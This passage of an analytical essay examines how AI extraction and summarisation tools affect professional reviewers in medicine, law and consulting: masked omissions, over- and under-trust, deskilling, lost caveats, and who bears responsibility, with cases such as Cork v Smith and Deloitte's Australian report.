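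Fluent text could hide omissions in particular, because it fills the space where a reader would otherwise see a gap. Maxim Topaz, a nursing and data science researcher interviewed by Federal Practitioner, argues that AI scribes tend to insert plausible language that "can mask omissions". For example, a patient might say that a new tablet makes her dizzy, while the note reads "Medication reviewed, continue current treatment." That sentence may be true, but it fills the place where the note should mention the dizziness. An empty medication section would have prompted the doctor to ask what was missing.

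Topaz's account of how a gap might escape notice is convincing, but it is expert opinion, not an experimental result. A direct test would have reviewers check rough and polished drafts against the same source, with the same omissions in both, and compare how many omissions they catch in each. None of the studies above did this. The evidence supports only the conclusion that good writing can raise a reader's trust without any improvement in content. How many omissions people miss as a result is unknown.

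### When professionals trust AI too little

Researchers also study the opposite mistake, which they call disuse. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms often cause it. If software repeatedly reports gaps that don't exist, a reviewer may begin to ignore its reports and miss real gaps.

The clearest example is a randomised trial in 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested a language model built into the clinics' record system. The model issued a red alert when it classified something in the record as incorrect or harmful. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the outputs associated with these alerts and rated 91.8% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of the advice, partly followed 57.3% and did not follow the rest. The experts considered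 the clinicians' decisions unjustified in 71.6% of the cases.

This is strong evidence that professionals do not always defer to AI in real care, and that much of their resistance can be mistaken. It does not show that following the AI more often would have made patients healthier, because the trial found no significant difference in treatment failure between clinicians with and without the tool. Partial agreement can also be sensible. Choudhury and colleagues cite a study of intensive care clinicians who accepted some parts of the AI's treatment advice and rejected others.

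Their own participants rejected 16.5% of correct recommendations, although that figure includes cases where the participant ran out of time. They also cite a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists who relied mostly on their own judgement and followed correct advice more often than incorrect advice. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists, including those who received its advice, so the advised radiologists must have rejected or overlooked some correct answers.

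Another trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs that doctors were copying an AI's assessments into their notes by comparing the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with those of physicians who did not. A classification program could barely distinguish the two groups, and there were no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. This suggests there was little wholesale copying, but it is weaker evidence about omissions, because a note that lacks an important fact can still look normal.

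Distrust also does harm in extraction work, because a reviewer who redoes all of a reliable tool's work loses time she could have used to look for gaps elsewhere. The same calculation determines whether she is too sceptical or too trusting.

### Warnings, explanations and confidence signals

A general warning that AI can make mistakes may do little to prevent over-trust. Law Society of Ireland's *Pinsents’ botched AI use sparks dependency alarm* describes letters that senior lawyers signed without knowing how their colleagues had relied on AI to research and draft them. The AI's answers came with a warning that they might not be entirely reliable, but nobody seems to have made further checks. The person who signs a document may never see a warning shown to the person who drafted it. Even if they do, the warning applies equally to every document, so it doesn't help them decide which ones to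 check.

More specific signals have produced better results. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a study in which 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic-light colour and the average rating from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

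The physicians received both kinds of information together, so it is unclear which one helped. The confidence interval also allows for a fairly small benefit. A similar signal might be useful for extracted material, but only if the models that produce it can compare the output with the source. Otherwise the signal could be positive for a summary that is plausible in every sentence but omits an important fact.

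Explanations help only in some conditions. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians, whose diagnoses were 11.3 percentage points less accurate when the AI advising them had a systematic bias. Explanations in the form of images did not significantly reduce this loss. But in Spitzer and colleagues' study, step-by-step reasoning seems to have helped radiologists reject wrong diagnoses more often than the lists did. *Trusting the Tool* offers a possible reason for the difference, citing research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the answer easier than doing the task alone. An explanation that only makes an answer sound more reasonable can increase over-reliance.

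Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer also reduces over-reliance, according to research cited in the same paper. But Spitzer and colleagues cite evidence that diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy more when doctors receive them before forming their own hypotheses. Deciding first may protect people from bad advice but make them less willing to accept good advice, so its value depends on how often the tool is right.

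Links from extracted values to their sources should reduce over-trust in wrong values, because they make checking easy. But a lawyer who follows ten links and finds ten correct clauses may also become more confident that the table is complete, although the links don't show whether anything was left out.

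## How the reviewer's job changes when a tool does the reading

A lawyer who checks an AI-generated table by following its links to ten clauses reads only those clauses. If she had extracted them herself, she would also have read the surrounding contract text, and what she noticed there might have changed her advice even if it never appeared in a table.

### What reading gives besides the extracted items

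The tenant's solicitor needs the termination date, the notice period and the landlord's waiver. While she looks for these in the lease, the amendments and the letters, she learns things she wasn't looking for. After a dozen letters she knows the landlord usually replies within a week, so his two-month silence after the tenant's last letter stands out. She sees that an amendment gives the termination date as 24 June while a letter from the landlord's agent gives 30 June. She also finds a complaint about damp that the tenant never mentioned, which may explain why the landlord waived the penalty.

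A tool could extract the date, the notice period and the waiver correctly and leave her knowing none of this. The case for thinking that her advice depends on it runs as follows:

1. To draw a conclusion from extracted items, a professional has to decide what each one means and how much weight it deserves.
2. Those decisions often depend on other facts in the source. Whether the solicitor can rely on the waiver, for instance, may depend on what the landlord wrote afterwards.
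3. Nobody can list all such facts in advance, because which ones matter depends on what else the file contains.
4. Someone who reads the file comes across many of them without having to ask.
5. Someone who has only the extracted items can therefore reason correctly from them, reach the wrong conclusion and have no reason to doubt it.

Better extraction of the listed items doesn't answer this argument. Tan and D'Souza (2026) say language models perform strongly on isolated extraction tasks, but the solicitor's difficulty is in how the items relate to each other and to the rest of the file.

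The third step is weaker when the work follows a fixed protocol, as in the systematic reviews that *Epistemic and ethical limits of large language models in evidence-based medicine* discusses. If the protocol defines every item and the method of calculation, a statistician can pool the results of 40 trials from a good table. But it is harder to judge from the table alone whether the trials are similar enough to pool.

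The fourth step depends on people reading attentively and remembering what they read. After 400 contracts, a lawyer may have forgotten the first. A table with a column for notice periods would show her the one unusual contract immediately, so a tool can improve her sense of what is usual, at least for anything that has a column. The argument therefore shows that extracted items are often not enough, but it doesn't show that a professional must read everything.

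### Delegating to a person and to a tool

Law firm partners have long advised clients based on associates' memos, and professors have written from their research assistants' notes. Much ordinary professional work would be impossible if people could only synthesise material they had read themselves.

Editing an existing draft can produce a worse result than writing from scratch. In *An Exploration of Post-Editing Effectiveness in Text Summarization* (Lai, Smith-Renner and colleagues, 2022), 72 people with experience in writing or communication summarised short texts. Some wrote their own summaries, and others edited one written by either a person or an AI model, without knowing which. For Reddit posts, raters gave the summaries written from scratch an average of 5.76 out of 7, the edited AI summaries 5.48 and the edited human ones 5.28. For news articles, the differences were not statistically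 significant.

Editing the human-written drafts for the Reddit posts may have given the worst result because those drafts were poor. The experiment also used an old AI model, and everyone had the original text of about 240 words in front of them. Still, the experiment is a reason not to blame AI for everything a reviewer loses by starting from someone else's selection.

A partner who has only a memo can also ask the associate who wrote it whether anything in the file seemed odd, and so hear about the damp. Current tools can answer questions about a file too, and can search it again each time. But each answer is another extraction that may omit something, and the reviewer has to think of the question. The associate may mention the damp without being asked because it struck her as strange. A developer can instruct a tool to report anything unusual, but what is unusual for this client may depend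 on facts that are not in the file.

An associate who couldn't find the landlord's reply would probably tell the partner, although people do sometimes hide their doubts, especially from a senior colleague. An extraction tool may give a false answer instead. In *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, Jensen, Danielsen and colleagues (2025) put 22 questions to the model about each of 11 trials of exercise to prevent falls. The model gave more false answers when the paper did not report the information, even though the researchers had worded questions so that it should first establish whether the study had collected the data. When they ran the whole extraction twice, the two runs agreed 98.2% of the time when the paper reported the information and 77.2% when it did not. These runs date from May 2024, and newer tools may be better at reporting that an answer is absent.

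After some months on a case, an associate can connect a new letter with one from last spring. Whether a tool can do so depends on how the firm sets it up. Jensen and colleagues started a new conversation for every article, as did Helms Andersen and colleagues when they tested ChatGPT, so the model could not detect contradictions between articles. A tool with access to the whole file, or to notes from earlier sessions, could make such comparisons. That would help with the current case, but it wouldn't train associates, who become better lawyers by reading files and may be reviewing them as partners in ten years.

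### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in industrial plants where machines ran the process and a human operator watched, ready to take over if something went wrong. Taking over requires more skill than normal operation, because the situation is likely to be unusual. But the operator has had less practice, because the machines do the routine work.

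Operators lose general skill, among other things. People recall knowledge more efficiently when they use it often, and Bainbridge argued that they develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. The first people to monitor an automated plant had usually run one by hand, so they could rely on old skills. She doubted that later generations would have those skills.

Operators also lose track of what the plant is doing. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to step in suddenly doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

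A solicitor who starts using an extraction tool still knows how to read a lease, but from the first file she knows less about each lease she reviews. Her general skill would fade more slowly. Her trainees are at greater risk, because they may never read enough leases to develop that skill.

The comparison with industrial plants has limits. An operator may have only seconds or minutes to respond, while a solicitor can usually delay her advice and open the file. Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. But a plant has alarms to alert the operator when to step in, and nothing alerts the solicitor when the tool has left out a letter. Such an omission does not meet Bainbridge's recommendation that automatic systems should fail obviously.

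Giving the monitor a routine duty doesn't help much either. Bainbridge noted that managers traditionally tried to keep operators attentive by having them write a log, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Ticking a box to confirm that one has reviewed a document has the same weakness.

Automation can also free people to think. In one experiment Bainbridge cites, pilots reported planning more with an autopilot than without one when the aircraft itself had an emergency. They reported planning less with it in abnormal conditions outside the aircraft, presumably because the autopilot was handling those conditions. A lawyer who spends less time reading could likewise spend more time on the client's strategy, provided the strategy doesn't depend on something she would have noticed by reading.

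Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because operators rarely have to intervene. For a law firm, this would mean having lawyers extract content from some files by hand, even when a tool could do it faster, and subtracting those hours from the time the tool saves.

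### Evidence on knowledge, effort and skill

Bainbridge also wondered how much operators would learn from a display so clear that they didn't have to think about it. Research on memory had suggested that people remember information better the more they process its meaning. Recent experiments with chatbots raise the same concern. Melumad's *Learning with AI falls short compared to old-fashioned web search* describes her research with Jin Ho Yun, in which people learned about a topic from either a language model's summary or an ordinary web search. The abstract, which appears in Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), covers seven experiments with 10,462 participants and reports that people who learn from the model's summaries risk shallower knowledge, even when the core facts are the same.

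Melumad and Yun attribute the difference to web searchers having to find and combine the sources themselves. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), 1,501 people rated advice that participants had written after their research, without knowing how the participants had researched it. They found advice based on language models less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy than advice based on web searches, and were less willing to adopt it.

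This supports the idea that reading gives more than a set of facts, but the participants were not professionals preparing a deliverable. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that their pay did not depend on the quality of their advice, and that people with a personal stake might behave differently. A lawyer who could be sued might dig further into a summary, but she might also have 40 other contracts to finish that day.

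Studies of language models in education have mixed results. *The calculator analogy* cites four meta-analyses from 2025 that associate their use with moderate to large gains in achievement and knowledge, though it treats the evidence as provisional. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* cites a study in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported greater engagement but did worse on tests than students who used traditional methods. The effect probably depends largely on whether people use the tool to work through the material or to avoid that work. A reviewer who uses an extraction tool to save reading time is closer to avoiding it.

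At work, people notice a change in where their effort goes. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI in their jobs at least weekly and collected 936 examples of tasks. Respondents usually found the thinking involved easier with AI:

| Activity | Examples in which respondents reported less effort with AI |
|---|---|
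| Recalling and finding information | 72% |
| Understanding it | 79% |
| Putting ideas together | 76% |
| Evaluating and checking quality | 55% |

Lee and colleagues identified a shift in respondents' comments from gathering information to verifying it. Of the respondents, 111 said AI made information easier to find, and 56 said they had to spend effort verifying it because it could be wrong. The researchers also identified a shift from solving problems to fitting the AI's response into the task and, more broadly, from doing the work to "stewardship", their term for directing the tool and judging its output while remaining accountable for the result.

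One woman used ChatGPT for market research that would otherwise have required reading "a lot of press reports" and several newsletters. She got the basics of each industry quickly, but someone who reads the trade press for months also learns which companies are in trouble and which forecasts nobody believes.

The checks that respondents described mostly tested whether the output was right. A partial exception was a nurse who compared an AI-written pamphlet for newly diagnosed diabetics with her hospital's guidelines. This could reveal missing advice as well as wrong advice, because the guidelines were an independent account of what patients need to know.

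In Lee and colleagues' survey, respondents reported thinking critically in about 60% of the examples. They were less likely to do so when they had more confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, and more likely when they had more confidence in their own. If people lose confidence in their abilities as they practise less, they might check less, and less skilfully. The survey cannot establish this because it found correlations at one point in time and relied on self-reports. Lee and colleagues also warn that some respondents confused less effort overall with less effort spent on critical thinking.

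Direct evidence of lost skill is scarce. The best-known study concerns colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for growths called adenomas that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced an AI detection tool. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

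Critics noted that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, almost doubled over the same period, so heavier workloads might explain some of the drop. The researchers did not randomise patients, so those examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from those seen earlier. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, although it might be long enough for them to get used to a tool that points out suspicious areas. Searching a video image is also very different from reading a file. The study makes loss of skill a serious possibility for other professions but does not show how large the loss would be.

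### How the tool's categories set the questions

A reviewer who starts from a table with columns for rent, term and notice period will tend to ask whether the entries are right, while one who starts from the letters might ask why the landlord and tenant fell out. Checklists have the same effect on junior lawyers, but a junior who reads the whole letter can still notice something that isn't on the checklist.

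*Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* discusses a similar risk in science, where researchers may believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test.

The wording of a category matters too, because a tool may interpret it differently from the reviewer. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues, 2026) compared researchers' and language models' decisions about which papers to include in six software engineering reviews. One model excluded a paper about Volvo Trucks because it classified the company as outside the software industry, while the researcher counted any company that develops software. A model also excluded papers on security audits and user interface design because it did not classify these as software development tasks.

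Models also included papers that didn't belong. One included a paper on diabetes in a review of women's participation in open-source projects because the paper mentioned open-source software for delivering insulin. A reviewer who looks through the list of included papers will probably spot that mistake. The omission of the Volvo paper is harder to notice because the paper isn't on the list and the heading "software industry" doesn't show how narrowly the model applied the term.

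Tools make it easy to change the categories. If a lawyer realises after 300 contracts that she should have recorded who can assign each contract to another company, a tool can run again with an extra column, whereas a person would have to reread all 300. But she has to realise it first, and reading is often how people discover what they should have recorded.

### How caveats disappear between drafts

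A tax adviser's conclusion often depends on carefully defined assumptions, for example that a company's directors make their decisions in a particular country. If a board paper leaves out an assumption that was in the technical note, as in Mondaq's example, the advice appears more definite than the adviser intended.

Small losses add up over repeated redrafts. Suppose a note contains ten assumptions and each redraft has a 98% chance of keeping each one, independently of the others. The chance of keeping all ten is 82% after one redraft and 36% after five.

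Language models can drop important details when they summarise an existing summary. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* describes a test in which ten models condensed human-written summaries of research articles. A version of Llama left out the dosage, frequency and effects of a drug for type 2 diabetes in young people, which made the drug seem more widely effective than the research showed.

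The most detailed evidence on repeated editing comes from a Microsoft study, *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), which tested 19 models on documents from 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography and music. In each test, a model made an edit and then reversed it, for example by splitting an accounting ledger into separate files by expense type and then merging them back into one. A perfect model would return the original document, so the researchers could measure the damage without anyone having to write a correct answer. They ran ten such pairs of edits in a row, and no person corrected the document in between.

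After these 20 edits, three of the best models available at the time (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) had lost or damaged 25% of the content on average. GPT 5.4 scored 94.3% after two edits and 71.5% after 20. In a separate test, it scored 91.4% after 20 edits on documents of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and 59.9% on documents of about 10,000.

However, about 80% of the damage came from occasional serious failures, in which a single pair of edits lowered the score by at least ten percentage points. Mondaq, by contrast, describes small changes that accumulate until the advice no longer reflects the original reasoning. A reviewer is more likely to notice that a quarter of a ledger is missing than that a sentence has lost the words "on the assumption that".

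Laban and colleagues classed a loss as deletion if the number of elements in a document fell, for instance if a recipe lost a step, and counted all other damage as corruption. Weaker models mainly deleted content, while the best models mainly corrupted it. A sentence that remained but lost its qualification would count as corruption, so the best models' low rate of deletion is not much reassurance about caveats. The study did not test caveats specifically, and its measurements don't establish how often they disappear.

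Redrafting advice is also a different task from reversible editing, and people usually read at least some of the drafts. Newer models may do better, since the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 14.7% to 71.5% between versions about 16 months apart. But a summary has to leave things out, so even a model that edits perfectly has to select which caveats to keep. A reviewer who knows the original material can see that a confident sentence in the board paper depended on an assumption in the original.

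### Three ways to divide the work

How much the reviewer loses depends on who reads the sources first and whether the other party sees the result.

| Arrangement | What the person reads | How an omission can come to light |
|---|---|---|
| The tool extracts and a person verifies | The output, and as much of the source as the check requires | The person notices a gap or searches the source |
| A person extracts and the tool checks as a second reader | The whole source | The tool suggests an item that the person missed |
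| The person and the tool extract independently | The whole source | Somebody compares the two extractions and finds a difference |

Having a person verify the tool's extraction saves the most reading, and it produced accurate tables in the trials on systematic reviews. But the person learns the least about material outside the table. In the other two arrangements, a person still reads everything and can notice the damp or the conflicting dates.

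If the tool sees the person's extraction before making its own, it may be better at finding wrong entries than missing ones, as the language models were when they reviewed lists of words. Independent extraction avoids this because the tool has no list to start from, and the differences between the two results can help estimate what both have missed. Either way, an item that both miss will not appear in the comparison.

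Most studies of AI as a "second reviewer" have the tool extract data without seeing the human version, so they actually test independent extraction. Helms Andersen and colleagues found that recall was 92% for Elicit and 89% for ChatGPT. For data on each review's main outcome, which are usually the most important, recall was only 77% for Elicit and 80% for ChatGPT.

These figures count an entry as correct even if it lacked one data point, because the human extractor was expected to have it already. That is reasonable for a second reader unless the human missed the same point, in which case it would stay missing. When only entries with all the relevant data count as correct, Elicit got 89% right and ChatGPT 84%.

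Jensen and colleagues decided beforehand that a tool could serve as second reviewer if at least 80% of its answers were correct and fewer than 10% were false. ChatGPT-4o got 92.4% correct and 5.2% false, and in the remaining 2.5% some or all of the information was missing. Extraction with ChatGPT-4o took 3.5 hours, compared with about 25 to 30 hours for the human extractors. Both studies used tools from mid-2024 and compared them with data that two people had already extracted and agreed on. They show that a tool can produce a reasonably complete second extraction, but they don't show how many of one person's omissions it would find.

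Mäntylä and colleagues offer some evidence on that, although their reviewers were selecting papers rather than extracting data. They classified 108 disagreements between people and models across the six reviews and attributed only five to human error. In four of those five, people had included a paper that a model rejected, and in the other, a person had left out a paper that a model included.

That is a lot of disagreements to examine for one missed paper. But in most of these reviews, several researchers had already compared their decisions, which would have removed many mistakes. The missed paper came from a review that one researcher had screened alone, and a tool is more useful where nobody else checks the work. The number of disagreements also depends heavily on the model. In one review, the researchers changed their rule for combining the models' decisions, partly because one model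 accepted almost any claim of relevance to industry. Under the original rule, the models would have included 228 papers, while the researcher chose 33.

Helms Andersen and colleagues propose that AI should replace the second extractor, and that the second person should instead resolve differences between the tool and the first extractor. This could save a good deal of time in a field that already requires two people to extract the data. A consultant with 300 client files has no second extractor to replace. Reading everything and then running the tool would take her longer than her current practice, so she is likely to let the tool read first.

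## Who answers for what is missing

A consultant who has a tool read her client's files still signs the report. If the tool leaves out something material and she doesn't notice, the client may ask who is responsible. That question can mean at least four things, and who is responsible often depends on which one the client means.

### Four senses of responsibility

| Sense | Question | Answer if the solicitor's advice lacks the landlord's waiver |
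|---|---|---|
| Cause | What produced the gap? | The tool did not extract the letter, and nobody added it |
| Duty | Who was supposed to prevent it? | The solicitor, and the partners who decide how the firm works |
| Blame | Who did less than others could fairly expect? | It depends on how she checked and how much a good check would have found |
| Compensation | Who has to make good the loss? | Probably the firm or its insurer |

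Extraction software can leave something out, but it has no duties and cannot compensate anyone. A firm may have to compensate a client even if none of its staff was careless, for instance because its contract promised a complete review. A solicitor who signs her tool's notes without reading them has been careless, and can be blamed for it, even if the notes turn out to be complete.

### From signature to fault

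Much of the commentary on AI mistakes moves quickly from the signature on a document to the fault of the person who signed it. Written out in steps, the reasoning is:

1. Whoever signs a deliverable answers for it.
2. They therefore have a duty to verify it.
3. Anyone who takes reasonable care can verify it.
4. If a material gap gets through, the person who signed did not take reasonable care and is at fault.

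Professional rules strongly support the claims that signers are accountable and must verify. The leading English case is the High Court's *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025), which concerned two lawyers who had cited fictitious cases in separate proceedings. Dame Victoria Sharp held that lawyers who use AI for legal research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources, such as official databases of legislation and judgments, before using them in their work. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on other people's AI research, and she compared it to a lawyer's responsibility for a trainee's work. She also summarised the solicitors' code of conduct, which makes solicitors accountable for work that others do on their behalf. *Responsible Legal Augmentation*, a peer-reviewed article on the case, interprets the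 judgment as a middle course between banning AI and accepting its output uncritically.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), its ethics guidance on generative AI, leaves more to the lawyer's judgement. Vaquill AI, which sells legal data, quotes the opinion's position that the level of verification depends on the tool and the task. Lawyers who manage a firm must also set clear policies on AI use.

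For evidence reviews, Flemyng and colleagues require authors to justify their use of AI by showing that the tool is sound and suits their review. Authors should consider who will use the review and how much error its conclusions can tolerate. They should also report any steps they took to verify the output.

These rules establish who has the duty to check. But the argument's conclusion is about blame, and it follows only if a reasonable check would have found the gap.

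### A case where a short check would have been enough

A reasonable check would have prevented the mistake in *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026), an insolvency case usually known as *Cork v Smith*. Judge Mullen describes a routine application by the law firm Pinsent Masons to replace an insolvency practitioner who was changing firms. The draft order would also have released the practitioner from liability for his past cases. The judge asked what power he had to grant that release in cases where the practitioner was a liquidator.

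A junior associate put the question to an AI program the firm was piloting, and it produced the wording of a nonexistent rule that gave the court exactly this power. The junior associate sent the wording to a senior associate without mentioning AI. The senior associate had once looked for such a power and found none, but she assumed her colleague had found something she had missed. The partner took the wording at face value and approved the letter to the court. The senior associate then gave the letter only a cursory review because the partner had already checked it.

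Neither supervisor looked up the rule, and the junior associate apparently didn't either, although the program's replies included repeated advice to do so and a note that it would take only a few minutes. The judge looked it up on the government's legislation website and found that the quoted text was not there. The firm then sent a second letter, also drafted with AI, which presented the text as a summary of several rules. The judge could not accept this explanation.

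He publicly admonished the firm and the two supervisors, and left any finding of misconduct to the Solicitors Regulation Authority, to which the firm had already reported itself. He decided not to pursue contempt proceedings against the junior associate. The firm agreed to pay its former clients' extra costs.

All four senses of responsibility apply here, but not all to the same party. The program produced the false text, and all three lawyers had a duty to check it. The judge accepted that the supervisors had not meant to mislead him, but still saw a prima facie case that they had breached their duty not to do so, because they remained accountable for work they supervised. His harshest comments were for the junior associate, who had seen the program's warnings, and the firm bore the cost.

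The firm's AI policy required a qualified person to check client work for accuracy and completeness. In this case, somebody could check accuracy by opening a single rule, but to check completeness, the supervisors would have had to search the insolvency legislation for anything else relevant to the judge's question.

### Whether reasonable care would find an omission

The claim that reasonable care is enough is much weaker for omissions. Clinicians who had the source and were looking for missing content found only about half of it. A reviewer can therefore work harder than most and still miss an omission, so missing one is poor evidence of carelessness.

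A hypothetical calculation shows the difference. Suppose half of all reviewers are careless and miss 95% of errors of every kind. The other half are careful and look up every citation, so they miss only 2% of invented citations, but they still miss 50% of omissions. If a reviewer misses an invented citation, there is a 98% chance that the reviewer was careless (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.02)). If a reviewer misses an omission, the chance is 66% (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.50)). Anyone who inferred carelessness from a missed omission alone would be wrong about a third of the time.

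It is fairer to judge reviewers by what they did than by what they missed. Negligence law generally takes this approach, requiring reasonable skill and care rather than a perfect result. But few professional rules describe what reasonable care means when reviewers use an AI tool to extract content instead of reading the sources themselves.

Opinion 512 is an exception. It gives the example of a lawyer using a tool to summarise a large number of long contracts. She would not necessarily have to read them all if she had tested the tool on a smaller set, compared its summaries with the contracts by hand and found them accurate. If the tool then drops an important clause from one contract, perhaps nobody at the firm is to blame. The client has still lost money, and an ethics opinion doesn't determine who should pay.

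Some professional duties also depend on what the professional knows. The solicitors' code requires solicitors to draw a court's attention to relevant cases and legislation that are likely to have a material effect on the outcome, but only those they are aware of. If a solicitor's research tool leaves out an unfavourable case and she never learns of it, she doesn't breach this duty by failing to mention it. She may still breach the separate duty to provide a competent service, or the duty not to mislead the court, including by omission. *Cork v Smith* suggests that an honest mistake can breach the duty not to mislead, but the mistake there was a false statement. It is uncertain how the duty would apply to a gap that the solicitor had no particular reason to suspect.

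A defender of the sign-off argument can reply that professionals should not sign a document they cannot verify. This is a good reply, because the fault lies in promising more than one has checked. A consultant who tells her client that a tool summarised the 300 files and that she read 30 of them has not made a false promise. If she implies that she studied all 300, she is at fault even if nothing is missing. But the reply depends on the person who signs also being able to decide how long the review takes, what the client is told about it and whether to use the tool. Junior consultants often lack this authority, which senior partners usually have.

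### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

The best-documented case in consulting is a report Deloitte wrote for Australia's employment department, DEWR. In December 2024, DEWR commissioned the firm to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, which City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report* describes as part of a welfare system that automatically penalises jobseekers. DEWR wanted independent advice on whether the system behind the framework worked as intended. The contract was worth A$439,000, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025). The final report is dated 4 July 2025.

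On 22 August, a journalist told the department that a welfare academic had found a significant number of errors in Deloitte's report. The report attributed two works to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed, although she had written blog posts with similar titles. An article attributed to another scholar also appeared not to exist. A third scholar's article was real but cited under the wrong title, and the journalist suggested that Deloitte had misused its argument. *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) adds that the report contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment.

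Deloitte's staff apologised and described the errors as poorly transcribed citations. On 2 September, the firm wrote to Australia's Department of Finance that it had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that these tools had probably contributed to the errors. DEWR had agreed to specific AI tools for analysing computer code, but objected that nobody had told it about these other uses. Deloitte acknowledged that it had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI use. DEWR asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the fee.

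Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a review of the report, and the firm sent a corrected version on 26 September. Tadros and Karp counted more than a dozen deletions of nonexistent references and footnotes. The firm maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations. In a letter of apology the following month, Deloitte (2025) took responsibility for the fact that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed", without blaming any individual. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) notes that the department replaced the report again on 3 February 2026 to make further corrections.

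An outsider could find these errors because anyone can look up whether a book exists. The main findings, however, depended on the system's code, its business rules and the department's policies. There is no evidence that the AI tools used on the code missed anything important, but an academic who had only the published report would have had little chance of noticing if they had. Deloitte listed corrections to the citations, the summary of a court case, the wording, and the methodology sections, which now record the AI tools that the department had agreed to. The methodology change repaired an omission about how the firm had worked, rather than adding a missing finding about the welfare system.

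### Lack of care or a moral crumple zone

Many professionals regard such failures as ordinary carelessness with a new tool. SHMA (2026) argues that *Cork v Smith* is about professional responsibility and is "not a case about technology". In *AI in practice*, Menzies (2026) likewise says that technology may support accountants' work but doesn't reduce their responsibility for its accuracy. On this view, using AI doesn't excuse professionals from checking the sources, because the sources are available and checking them has always been part of the job.

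The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* applies this view to *LeTennier*, a case in which a lawyer's appeal papers contained 23 fake citations, many of them filed after he knew of the problem. The judges were not impressed by his claim that 90% of his citations were accurate, and he had to pay $5,000 for the misconduct. The article concludes that lawyers have to validate every fact and citation before they file.

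That is a sensible rule for fabrications, but a lawyer could follow it and still leave out the precedent that decides the appeal.

Other writers think the reviewer often takes the blame for a system that he or she could not control. Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), compares this person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, protecting the technology's reputation, even though the operator had limited control over what it did. Her main examples are the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

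In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight expected of them, so the policies create a false sense of security and allow agencies and suppliers to avoid accountability for the harm their systems cause. Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify its use, provide evidence that the planned human oversight works, and let the public review the justification.

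Neither Elish's nor Green's account fits the junior associate in *Cork v Smith*, who controlled the letter, had received several explicit warnings and had free access to the rule. Both accounts fit the supervisors slightly better, because nobody had told them about the AI. But the supervisors knew that a junior colleague had written the letter, and checking the rule would have revealed the error whether a person or an AI had made it.

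There are also reasons not to apply the idea of a crumple zone to professionals in general. A partner has far more freedom than a plant operator to refuse a tool, ask for more time or decline to sign. Clients pay professionals partly for accepting responsibility. If reviewers could always blame the system, they would have less reason to check. Green also studied government algorithms, many of which predict or recommend something about a person. Overseeing those is different from checking an extraction.

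The idea is more convincing for a hospital doctor whose employer chose the scribe, deletes the recordings after sign-off and schedules patients so closely that she has two minutes for each note. Suppose the scribe leaves out a drug reaction that the patient mentioned in passing. The doctor signed the note and had a duty to check it, but her employer and the supplier made most of the decisions that determined whether she would notice the omission.

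Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must also enable those people to remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

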